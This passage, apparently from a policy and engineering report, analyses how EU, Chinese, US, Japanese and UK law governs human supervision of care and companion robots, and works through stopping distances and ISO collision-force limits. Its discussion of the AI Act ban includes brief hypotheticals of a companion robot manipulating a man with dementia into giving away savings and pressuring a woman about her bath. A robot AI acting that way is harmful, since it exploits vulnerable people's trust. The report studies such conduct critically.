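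That last sentence is much weaker than a ban on unsupervised robots. The regulation defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance through a device, so the device has to be on, but nobody has to be looking at it. A carer's phone that is connected to the robot but lying in a drawer might be enough to let the robot run all night.

The words "where relevant" weaken the rule further. Annex III doesn't specify when the function is relevant, and the manufacturer carries out the risk assessment that determines which requirements apply. The maker of a small, slow robot that carries water could reasonably conclude that remote supervision would not reduce any risk, and the ban on operating without it would then presumably not apply. That conclusion would be hard to defend for a robot that goes from room to room lifting people. Its supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of its operation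 and movement, which in a bedroom probably includes the person in bed.

A remote operator who steers the robot does more than the supervisory function permits. The regulation treats this person as a driver, and a remote-controlled machine must stop by itself if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The robot would therefore stop if the connection broke, but it would stop when the video froze only if the signal depended on the video still being live.

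The regulation also requires designers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, and one of the principles they must take into account is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This principle agrees with the research on attention since Mackworth, and a maker who assumes that a carer will watch the robot on a screen all night goes against it. But the regulation does not define "lengthy" in minutes, and designers only have to take the principle into account, which makes it weaker than a prohibition.

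Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must respond to people appropriately, for instance through words or gestures, and tell operators what it is about to do and why. Operators are the people who install, run, adjust, clean, repair or move a machine, which includes the carer. The woman in bed is an "exposed person", the regulation's term for someone in the danger zone, so the robot must respond to her appropriately but does not have to tell her what it is about to do or why.

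It must also be possible "at all times" to correct a machine of this kind so that it remains safe. This is a design requirement, so it doesn't require someone able to correct the machine to be available at all times. The control system also has to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and enable the recording of data on its safety software's decisions. This data must be kept for a year, so there would probably be a record of the failed braking in the ETUC's forklift example. However, the record exists only to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that asks for it, so a driver or a resident's family can't use this rule to demand it.

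Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard, and no moving part of the machine, or anything it is holding, may fall. A wheeled delivery robot can comply by braking, but a lifting robot that dropped a patient in a power cut would fail. A two-legged humanoid that collapses when its battery dies seems to fail too. This does not ban legged robots, because under Annex III, where the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the manufacturer must get as close as possible.

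Finally, most machines need an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly, and that doesn't create new risks. Manufacturers can leave it out where it wouldn't reduce the risk, and separate rules cover the driving of mobile machines. Under the regulation, emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". This makes the safety engineers' ranking of measures legally binding on this point. The bedside robot's stop button would probably fail the requirement that people can reach it quickly.

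### Is a learned controller high-risk?

A maker might hope to avoid high-risk status by leaving all safety functions to the separate safety system and none to the robot's learned controller. This works for many machines, but not for the reason one might expect.

The controller is probably a safety component. Under the amended AI Act, AI is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health or safety, whatever its maker designed it for. The Act excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or efficiency, with no bearing on safety. The European Commission gives the example of software that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may care only about efficiency, but the doors could injure someone if the software went wrong. A controller that pulls a woman out of bed meets the test more clearly.

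A safety system that stopped every dangerous movement in time could change that, because a fault in the controller would then endanger nobody. Under the draft guidelines, danger is assessed in the context of the whole product rather than as a theoretical possibility. This argument doesn't hold at the bedside, because the safety system can't detect a trapped foot or a sore hip.

The controller does not meet the next condition for being high-risk, a requirement for outside assessment, so it is not high-risk however much harm it could do. The Machinery Regulation lists the machines that face stricter assessment procedures, and its entries on machine learning cover only systems "ensuring safety functions". A controller that only chooses movements is not among them. Lifting the woman out of bed doesn't put the robot on the list either, because the entry for devices that lift people covers only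 those with a risk of falling more than three metres.

If the same robot used a neural network to detect people and trigger the brakes, that network would probably be high-risk. This is not quite certain, because the list refers to "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation doesn't define. A maker could argue that a network which stops learning before it goes on sale doesn't evolve. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions authoritatively.

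This outcome usefully rewards manufacturers for keeping their safety systems simple enough to verify. But it leaves the learned controller, which is harder to check, outside the AI-specific rules on data, robustness and oversight, although Annex III of the Machinery Regulation still applies to the whole robot. A manufacturer that can assess its own robot may also judge it too leniently.

From 2 December 2027, a system can also count as high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes inferring emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions. Moving machinery to Section B doesn't affect systems on this list. A robot that reads a resident's face for signs of sadness could therefore fall directly under Article 14 for that function, while the arm that lifts her does not. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers inferring intentions from biometric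 data, so software that predicts from her movements that she wants to get up might count.

### Household appliances, radio equipment and toys

The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. Nearly every home robot has Wi-Fi, which makes it radio equipment, so the exclusion usually depends on whether the robot is a household appliance. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly is. The maker of a humanoid that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher could plausibly claim the exclusion, because the robot does an appliance's work. The claim is much weaker for a humanoid that steadies people on the way to the bathroom, since few people would call that an appliance. A robot sold to care homes doesn't qualify, because it isn't for domestic use.

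If this claim succeeds, the maker avoids all of Annex III, including its rules on the supervisory function and lengthy concentration. Radio equipment law requires products to protect health and safety, but it has no comparable chapter on autonomous machines.

The AI Act probably does not fill this gap. The amendment removed only machinery from Section A, so radio equipment and toys are still there. But the European Commission notes that radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess the safety of their products themselves, even if they don't follow official standards. The amended Act also disregards outside assessments that a law requires solely for reasons other than safety, such as radio interference. A home humanoid's Wi-Fi is therefore very unlikely to make it high-risk. The humanoid could end up with fewer oversight rules than a delivery robot in a care home, even though it walks on two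 legs, can fall over and has no professional nearby. The Commission could prevent this by stating that a machine that moves around among people and is strong enough to injure them is not a household appliance.

Toys are more likely to be high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the Commission gives AI that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. But a robot that a four-year-old might follow towards the stairs could qualify as high-risk. A talking toy could too, because the Commission counts serious psychological harm as harm to health. The guidelines also quote a recital of the new Toy Safety Regulation on toys with AI safety components that would need outside assessment. Such a toy remains high-risk even if its manufacturer avoids that assessment by applying official standards.

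The amendment still lets manufacturers avoid testing by an outside body if they also apply standards, or equivalent specifications, that cover the AI Act's requirements. A robot toy can therefore be high-risk without having been independently tested. Parents aren't deployers under the Act, so all the oversight measures ought to be built into the toy.

### Medical devices keep both regimes

Medical devices stayed in Section A, so a high-risk robot that is a medical device has to meet both medical device law and the AI Act. A single assessment procedure covers both. A lifting robot is a medical device if its maker sells it for a medical purpose, such as compensating for a disability. Medical device law also requires devices that are machines to meet machinery requirements where those are more specific than its own, so a hospital lifting robot can be subject to three sets of rules.

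The AI Act applies in full only if the device needs an outside assessment, which depends on its risk class. Ordinary powered patient hoists are usually in class I, the lowest, where manufacturers mostly assess their own products. The maker of a lifting robot could argue that it is just a more advanced hoist, and if regulators agreed, its AI would not be high-risk. Class I seems too low for a machine that decides by itself when to lift someone. A robot that also treats patients, for instance by training them to walk again after a stroke, is more likely to fall in a higher class.

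The overlap between the AI Act and product laws may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws in Section A already provide equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching parts of the AI Act. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital with a high-risk lifting robot will need competent supervisors in any case.

### Four robots

| Robot | Product law | High-risk under the AI Act? | Rules on oversight |
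| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital lifting robot, sold as a medical device | Medical device law, already in force; more specific machinery rules from 20 January 2027 | Yes, if its class requires outside assessment and a failure of its AI could hurt patients | Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2028 |
| Care-home delivery robot | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | Only if machine learning ensures a safety function, such as detecting people | Annex III from 20 January 2027; if high-risk, also the delegated acts by 2 August 2028, but not Article 26 |
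| Home humanoid | Radio equipment and consumer safety law, already in force, if it is a household appliance; otherwise the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | Almost certainly not as an appliance; otherwise as for the delivery robot | None specific to oversight as an appliance; otherwise as for the delivery robot, with no deployer in a private home |
| Robot toy | Toy Safety Directive now; Toy Safety Regulation from 1 August 2030 | Yes, if its AI is a safety component and toy law requires outside assessment or official standards in its place | Article 14 from 2 August 2028, with no deployer in a private home |

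The third column leaves aside emotion recognition, which could make part of any of these robots high-risk from December 2027.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will not cover the hospital robot or the toy if the model was already on sale before 2 August 2028, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling a single unit in time is enough, and that the maker can then keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of when they went on sale. A maker whose lifting robot is nearly ready in the spring of 2028 therefore has a reason to start selling it before August, although software updates may bring the robot under the rules later.

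### Vulnerable people in the statutes

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the provider didn't intend this. A companion robot that talked a man with dementia into giving away his savings would be a clear case.

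The law is harder to apply to milder pressure. The lonely man whose robot keeps suggesting a better subscription is neither old nor disabled, and loneliness may not count as a "specific social situation". The price of a subscription is also hardly significant harm. A robot that tells a woman with dementia that her daughter will be upset if she refuses her bath does exploit a disability, but a lawyer would struggle to show significant harm from one unwanted bath.

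Because of the amendment, a literal reading of the Act excludes high-risk AI in a machine from the Article 5 ban, but not less dangerous AI in the same machine. Only a short list of the Act's provisions applies to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 5 isn't on it. This probably matters little in practice, since the software that talks to residents is usually separate from the safety component, and the ban still covers that software. It would also be strange for a court to exempt AI from the ban because it was more dangerous.

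Article 9(9), which also covers physical harm, requires providers of high-risk systems to consider in their risk management whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. They only have to consider this, but a provider who has recorded that residents with dementia can't use the stop button will find it difficult to defend a design that depends on them using it. The delegated acts on machinery should include an equivalent rule, because Article 9 is among the requirements they must reflect.

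The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks from consumer products where more specific EU law does not address them. Companies assessing a product's safety must consider who will use it, particularly the risk to vulnerable consumers such as children, older people and people with disabilities. Where relevant, they must also consider functions that learn and evolve. The regulation is therefore useful for a home humanoid that falls outside the Machinery Regulation, although its maker could argue that radio equipment law already covers the risk. The regulation requires the product to be safe, but not that anyone be able to supervise it.

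The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI say that whether a smart door lock or an appliance's child lock is a safety component can depend on foreseeable conditions of use, particularly where children or vulnerable users are concerned. The same approach would suit robots, because a movement that only annoys a healthy adult may knock over someone with a walking frame. It could also protect people who belong to no vulnerable group, such as the sleeping athlete, if makers treated sleep as a foreseeable condition of use.

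## Rules in China, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom

China, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom have no law quite like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A robot at the woman's bedside would come under a mix of product safety law, medical device law and rules for the care home. China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for robots, but most of these are still proposals or advice.

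### China's proposed ethics standard

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on the plan to draw up these standards. The notice contains no clauses, so the ethics standard is so far only a description of what officials want it to cover. Once adopted, it would be binding, because China's Standardization Law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard.

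*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, summarises a planned Chinese standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard responds to the spread of humanoids into home companionship, care for older people, childcare and public services. A humanoid would have to indicate continuously that it is a robot while it is switched on. It could not encourage emotional dependence, and its makers would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship. Users would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact, and they would have to be able to turn off the robot's emotional mode with a single click. Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof code so that investigators could trace who was responsible for it.

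Companion robots for healthy adults seem to have shaped this list more than care robots did. In June 2026, the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid for emotional companionship. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,000 advance orders, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that UBTech and its competitors Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. Manufacturers often help write standards and know what is feasible, but a night carer would probably have asked sooner what happens when the user doesn't understand the question.

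### Could a user with dementia use these protections?

The confirmation rule would help the woman if silence counts as a refusal, because the robot would then have to wait. In the night scene, it greeted her and put an arm behind her back without waiting. But she might say yes without understanding what she was agreeing to, or say yes and be frightened by the arm a minute later. The Xinhua summary doesn't mention whether she could withdraw her confirmation, for instance by pulling away.

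Whether a care robot must ask the woman before lifting her depends on what "intimate" means. Washing someone is intimate in the ordinary sense, and perhaps so is lifting her by the armpits, but the drafters may mean only hugs, caresses and sex. In that case, the robot could lift her without asking. If the word covers care, the robot would need her confirmation even as she slid off the bed, so the standard would need an exception for emergencies. The exception would have to be narrow, because a home with too few staff could call almost any lift at night urgent.

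The one-click switch is less useful to her. She would have to know that the robot has an emotional mode, suspect that it was influencing her and remember where the switch was. The lonely man with the companion robot could do all of this but probably wouldn't want to, because he likes the robot. A four-year-old could turn the mode off and then turn it on again to get her friend back. Carers and relatives could use the switch on someone's behalf, but that raises the same question as María's monitoring robot, because a daughter might turn off company that her mother enjoys.

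The switch would turn off the robot's warm voice but leave its arms moving, so it is also not an emergency stop. If someone used it during a bath, the sudden change of manner might scare the person in the water. One of the other eight standards covers mechanical safety, and a rule on stopping would naturally belong there.

Continuous identification is easiest for the user because she doesn't have to do anything. She may forget a spoken reminder, and hearing it all night could upset her. A body that plainly looks like a machine would identify the robot constantly without words. It would also help the roommate, who never agreed to the arrangement and may wake to find the robot in the room.

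### Guardians and intervention in Chinese rules

The Xinhua summary doesn't mention guardians, but China's Civil Code has rules that the drafters could use. A spouse, adult child or other relative can act as guardian for an adult who cannot understand her own actions. Adults can also choose a future guardian in writing while they still have capacity. The guardian must respect the person's real wishes as far as possible and must not interfere in matters she can handle herself. Under a standard based on these rules, a guardian might confirm in advance that a robot may steady the woman on her way to the toilet, but the robot would still end the contact if she pulled away.

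China's clearest guidance on human intervention is in the research and development guidelines that the science ministry published on 30 November 2026. *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, developers should keep robots under effective human supervision and provide a way for people to take over control and to pause, adjust or end what the robot is doing. Robots for children, older people and disabled people need their own risk assessment and protective design. Developers should not optimise any companion robot for longer use or stronger attachment. For robots that keep learning, developers should define the limits of the robot's authority and the points at which a human must confirm.

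An expert quoted in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026) describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene, which is close to what Sterz and colleagues ask for. According to the same article, developers should reassess a robot after a major update, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting. A delivery robot that learned to lift people would need reassessment for all three reasons.

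The guidelines are not binding. *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) describes them as a reference for researchers and their institutions. They address people who design robots, not those who run care homes.

China has had binding rules on human-like AI services since 15 July 2026. They cover only sustained emotional interaction, according to the Hong Kong news agency report 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), so a robot that silently lifts people falls outside them. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them, for instance with a pop-up, if users seem to be growing dependent. 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, report that the rules forbid offering minors virtual relatives or partners, so a robot that plays grandmother to a child is already illegal in China, whatever happens to the ethics standard.

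The first draft of these rules, from December 2025, came closer to an emergency procedure. It required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Such a procedure would often be too slow to prevent injury from a robot's arms. In 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li recommends that companion robots have a physical emergency stop, a mode for minors and protective settings for older people, and thinks the existing rules need more detailed standards.

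### The United States

In the United States, the rules depend first on whether a robot is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot as one if its maker intends it to treat or compensate for a medical condition. The FDA has no general rule on supervising robots, but its rule for powered leg exoskeletons addresses supervision. Clinical testing must consider the "level of supervision necessary", and a training programme must enable the clinician, the user and a companion to use all the safety features. In 2014, the FDA allowed the sale of the first such device, the ReWalk, for people accompanied by a specially trained caregiver.

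This is the best rule on supervision in any of the four countries, because it makes the supervisor part of what the manufacturer must test. But the manufacturer must test a manual override only if the device has one, and nobody checks whether the companion is in the room when the device is used at home. The rule also wouldn't apply to the bedside robot, which isn't an exoskeleton. Ordinary powered patient lifts don't need FDA clearance before sale, but they lose that exemption if they use fundamentally different technology from existing lifts. A machine that decides when to lift someone very likely uses such technology, so the FDA would probably review it before sale and could ask who is supposed to supervise it.

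A home humanoid with no medical purpose comes under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires no approval before sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall. Independent laboratories must test toys against a mandatory safety standard, but no equivalent test exists for products used by people with dementia. The act doesn't require that anyone be able to supervise a robot, and its main safeguards, reporting and recalls, work only after somebody has noticed the danger.

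In the United States, the strongest protection for a resident who can't supervise a robot would come from the federal rules for nursing homes. Homes that take part in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid must give each resident "adequate supervision and assistance devices to prevent accidents". Supervision here means looking after the resident, not watching the robot, but a home that left a resident alone with a lifting robot would find it hard to defend its supervision of either. The rule doesn't cover assisted living, which the states regulate and where many people with dementia live.

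Recent American legislation has mainly addressed machines that talk, and none of the measures described here regulates a robot's physical movements. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, could cover a social robot that maintains a relationship with its user. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. This test doesn't suit people with dementia, who may mistake a robot for a nurse when a reasonable person would not. New York avoids this problem by requiring a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. In Congress, the GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In January 2026, a California bill, SB 867, proposed a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots.

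### Japan

Japan influences care robots mainly through public funding. The economy and health ministries keep a list of priority care technologies, which guides funding for development and for purchases by care facilities. Since April 2025 the list has had nine fields, including transfers, bathing, monitoring and a new, separate field for dementia support.

The specifications on this list assume that a carer is present. A transfer aid that the carer doesn't wear must supply some or all of the lifting force, and one carer must be able to use it alone throughout the transfer. A carer is therefore always operating the machine when it lifts a resident. Panasonic's Resyone, one of the first products certified under ISO's standard for personal care robots, is also designed for a carer to operate. Half of the bed detaches and becomes a wheelchair, so a single carer can move the resident without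 lifting her. Such certification is voluntary, but buyers and funders can ask for it.

Since 2021, Japan has let some nursing homes schedule fewer night staff if they have monitoring devices for every resident, communication equipment for all night staff and a committee that looks after safety. A traditional home with 26 to 60 residents can go from two night carers to an average of 1.6, with at least one always present. This may be reasonable for sensors, which save carers from doing rounds that wake people up. But a carer working alone can't operate a transfer aid while answering an alert on another floor. The government should require evidence from night shifts before it lets patrolling humanoids such as cinnamon count towards lower staffing.

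Japanese care facilities also may not physically restrain residents except in an emergency, when the danger is pressing, nothing else will work and the restraint is temporary. A robot that held the woman in bed every night would break this rule even if it never injured her. Japan's 2025 AI law adds little to this protection because it sets no penalties for companies and no rules on supervising robots.

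### The United Kingdom

British machinery law still follows the older EU directive, through the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008. These regulations require guards and emergency stops but do not require a supervisory function for autonomous machines. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law, so the new EU rules will apply there from January 2027. Manufacturers that sell across Europe will probably build one model for all of these markets, which would give British users some of the benefit of the new rules.

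The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, oversees robots with a medical purpose. As in the EU, makers of ordinary patient hoists largely assess their own products, and the device rules do not specify who should supervise a lift. For consumer robots, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require companies to consider the people most at risk, "in particular children and the elderly". This requirement can count against a robot whose safety depends on an older user pressing a button, but only as part of an overall judgment of the product's safety.

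Workplace law addresses supervision more directly. The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 require an employer to ensure that a competent person plans every lifting operation and that it is "appropriately supervised". The Health and Safety Executive applies these regulations to hoists in care homes, and a robot's arms don't seem to be exempt. A home that let a robot lift the woman while its only carer was upstairs would have to argue that the lift was appropriately supervised without a carer in the room. A family that bought the same robot would have no such duty, because it isn't an employer.

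In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects care homes and can prosecute a provider for unsafe care that causes avoidable harm. It bases its expectations on binding regulations, which require safe equipment, safe use of it and enough competent staff, but set no ratio of staff to residents. An inspector could reasonably ask who on the night shift knows how to stop the robot and how long that takes. Staff would need to have tried it to give a good answer. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspectorates.

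In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a carer who touches someone without valid consent if the carer has taken reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and, at the time, reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the touching is in their best interests. A robot doesn't hold beliefs in the sense the Act requires, so if it lifts the woman by itself at night, nobody may have held the necessary beliefs at that moment. A care plan written in the afternoon is some evidence, but it can't take account of whether she only wanted to sit up. The home would be in a much stronger legal position if a carer came to the bed and made the decision.

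### The four countries compared

The strictest requirements for a human to be present come from rules on care work and lifting, which mostly do not apply in private homes. The texts written specifically for robots focus more on emotional dependence, and the most ambitious of them are not yet binding.

| Question | China | United States | Japan | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must be able to intervene? | A human, unnamed, under guidance only | A trained companion for some exoskeletons; nursing homes must supervise residents | One carer, in the specification for transfer aids | Whoever the employer appoints to supervise a lift |
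| Children, older and disabled people | No virtual relatives or partners for minors; special risk assessment advised for all three groups | Independent testing of toys; nothing similar for older users | Dementia care is a funding priority; restraint only in emergencies | Product safety must consider children and older people; capacity law governs touch |
| Binding law | Rules on emotional AI services; Civil Code on guardians | FDA, consumer safety and nursing home rules; state chatbot laws | Rules on staffing and restraint in care facilities | Machinery, medical device, lifting and care regulations |
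| Draft or proposal | Nine mandatory humanoid standards, including ethics | GUARD Act and SB 867, as introduced | Revision of the ISO standard used for certification | None specific to care robots among the rules above |
| Guidance or voluntary | Research and development guidelines | FDA guidance for manufacturers | Priority list, which steers funding; safety certification | CQC guidance on meeting the regulations |

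## Contact limits and safe stops

A law can require that somebody be able to stop a robot, but that person also needs enough time to do it. Suppose the bedside robot's hand is 40 cm from the woman's chest and moves towards her at 0.5 metres per second (m/s). It would reach her in 0.8 seconds, before a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react could stop it. A safety system that detects the danger in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly over 0.2 seconds would stop the hand 30 cm short of her. The hand would travel 5 cm before the brakes act and 5 cm while it slows down.

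These figures are illustrative, but 1.5 seconds is a realistic reaction time. Young adults waiting with a finger on a key respond to a light in about a quarter of a second. A supervisor that fast would stop the hand after 17.5 cm, but few carers stand waiting with a finger on the button. Drivers are a closer comparison, because they have to notice something, decide what it means and move a foot to the brake. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, psychologist Marc Green's 2000 review of driving studies, gives their reaction time as 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when they knew the signal was coming, about 1.25 seconds for the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Even if a supervisor reacted in 0.75 seconds, the hand would still hit the woman, though the brakes would have slowed it to about 0.35 m/s.

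Slowing the robot helps more than having a supervisor who reacts faster. At 0.1 m/s, the robot's hand takes four seconds to cover 40 cm, which gives an attentive carer at the bedside time to stop it. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first national standards for humanoids, which apply from 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which it compares to half an adult's strolling pace. At that speed, the hand covers 40 cm in 0.8 seconds, which is enough time for a good safety system to react but hardly any for a person.

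### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring is one protection that needs no supervisor. The safety system continuously measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and slows or stops the robot before they can collide. The required distance is the sum of how far the person could walk before the robot stops, how far the robot moves before it starts braking, how far it moves while braking, and a margin for measurement errors.

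Designers usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. With the safety system from the first example, the person could walk 48 cm in 0.3 seconds, and the robot would add its 10 cm. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is 58 cm away, plus the margin. Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, so the robot may begin to stop too late if the person moves faster than assumed. A resident who topples towards the robot, for example, may be moving faster than 1.6 m/s by the time she reaches it. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually known as ISO 13482, tells designers who borrow such figures to consider whether they suit elderly people and children. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), repeats the warning.

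The sensors also have to detect the person. A laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane at shin height can miss the head of someone leaning over from a chair, or a hand on the floor.

A humanoid needs much more room because it can fall over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the work of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' association. One chapter suggests, as an illustration rather than a rule, a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. If someone entered it, the robot would put both feet on the ground and hold nearly still, posed so that any fall would be away from the person. The humanoids in the study average 163 cm in height, so the zone would fill most of a small bedroom. The woman in bed would be inside it whenever the robot came to help her.

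Prather and Keller also describe ISO 4448-1, a technical report on robots in public areas. It introduces a "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained. ISO wrote the report with pavements in mind, but the sleeping roommate fits all four descriptions. A shy distance would suit her because the robot has no reason to touch her.

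### How hard may a robot hit someone?

A robot that has to touch a person can't protect them by keeping its distance. Designers instead rely on force limiting, which means keeping any contact too weak to injure. They can make the moving parts lighter, slower or softer, or limit the force of the motors.

A simple model gives the peak force of a collision. It treats the robot's arm and the part of the body it hits as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring is the flesh and bone that give way. Only part of the arm's energy of motion goes into the spring, because the person also moves back. The reduced mass μ accounts for this. For a robot of mass *m* and a body part of mass *M*, μ = *mM*/(*m* + *M*). At the moment of greatest compression *x*, all the available energy of motion is in the spring, so

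½μ*v*² = ½*kx*²

where *v* is the speed at impact and *k* the stiffness of the body part. The force in a spring is *F* = *kx*. Solving the first equation for *x* and substituting it gives

*F* = *v*√(μ*k*)

Suppose an arm with a moving mass of 10 kg hits an adult's chest at 0.5 m/s. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, models the chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is 10 × 40/50 = 8 kg. The force briefly peaks at 0.5 × √(8 × 25,000), or about 224 newtons, which is roughly the weight of a 23 kg suitcase.

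The specification limits sustained contact with the chest, such as an arm pressing someone against a wall, to 140 N. Contact lasting under half a second may reach 280 N. The collision in the example is acceptable if the person can recoil and the arm backs off, but not if the arm keeps pushing with the same force. These rules are now in ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the standard's revision took nearly eight years and incorporated the safety requirements for collaborative applications.

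Other collisions at the same speed come out quite differently in the same model:

| Collision at 0.5 m/s | Peak force | Limit for brief contact | Limit for lasting contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kg arm, adult's hand | 103 N | 280 N | 140 N |
| 10 kg arm, adult's chest | 224 N | 280 N | 140 N |
| 10 kg arm, adult's face | 239 N | None given | 65 N |
| Whole 66 kg humanoid, adult's chest | 395 N | 280 N | 140 N |

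The face is the worst place for a robot arm to hit. To keep the force there below 65 N, the arm would have to move at under 0.14 m/s. In a factory, the designer can usually keep robots away from people's heads, but a feeding robot works at the mouth, and a lifting robot leans over the head of a person in bed.

The last row uses the average weight of the humanoids in the IEEE study. The estimate is pessimistic because a humanoid isn't one rigid block, but it shows that how hard a robot hits depends on its weight as well as its speed. The Chinese recommendation of 0.5 m/s may therefore be fine for a light robot but too fast for a heavy one.

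In the chest example, the force peaks about 0.03 seconds after first contact. A safety system that takes 0.1 seconds to detect a problem can shorten the push that follows but can't reduce the peak. The designer has to limit the peak force in advance through speed, mass and padding. A soft cover as compliant as the chest would cut it from 224 N to about 158 N. But Prather and Keller found that all the humanoids they surveyed, except those from 1X and Clone, had shells of hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

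ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, because 224 N from a padded palm may leave no mark, while the same force from a protruding bolt breaks the skin.

None of these limits was made for a robot that carries people. A 60 kg woman weighs about 590 N. If the robot's arm behind her back supported half of that, it would push with 295 N, well over the 210 N that the specification allows for lasting contact with the back. Such a lift need not hurt, since the sling of an ordinary hoist carries a person's whole weight by spreading it out. But a manufacturer can't cite the limits for collaborative arms as proof that a lift is safe. Prather and Keller describe helping an elderly person out of bed as "currently beyond the collaborative standard". They also warn against applying the limits to chance collisions with bystanders without a separate risk assessment.

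### Whose pain the limits describe

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 spots on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limit for each spot is the 75th percentile of these pressures, so for a typical spot most of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a separate review of 188 sources and are meant to prevent even minor injuries such as bruises.

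These are reasonable limits for factory workers. A worker can feel the contact, step back and complain to a supervisor. Older people often have thinner skin and more brittle bones, and many take medicines that make them bruise easily. A woman with dementia may also be unable to tell anyone that the robot hurts her, so it could repeat the same painful contact every morning. ISO 13482, published in 2014, stated that no exhaustive and internationally recognised pain or injury limits existed for collisions. ISO suggested that later editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

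The model can understate the risk to children. If the same 10 kg arm hits a child whose upper body has a mass of 10 kg, and the stiffness is the same, the peak force is only about 177 N, because the impact pushes the lighter body away more easily. But the child's ribs may tolerate less force, and the child may be knocked down. An arm that would hit an adult on the hip may hit a four-year-old in the face, where the adult force limit is less than half the limit for the hip.

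A painless push can also be dangerous if it makes someone fall. Suppose a person weighing 50 kg stands with her centre of gravity 10 cm in front of her heels, and a robot pushes her backwards at a height of 1.2 m. A steady push of about 41 N would tip her over if she didn't step back. A healthy adult would step back without thinking, but a resident with a walking frame might not manage it. The limit for lasting contact with the chest is more than three times as high, so a robot can stay within every contact limit and still cause a fall that breaks her hip.

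Designers who don't know how much force a frail person can bear should at least choose slower speeds than they would for workers. Force in this model is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves the force. For the retired engineer with brittle bones, a slower lift is a minor inconvenience. But a robot should not slow down while steadying someone who has begun to fall.

### Failures and misreadings

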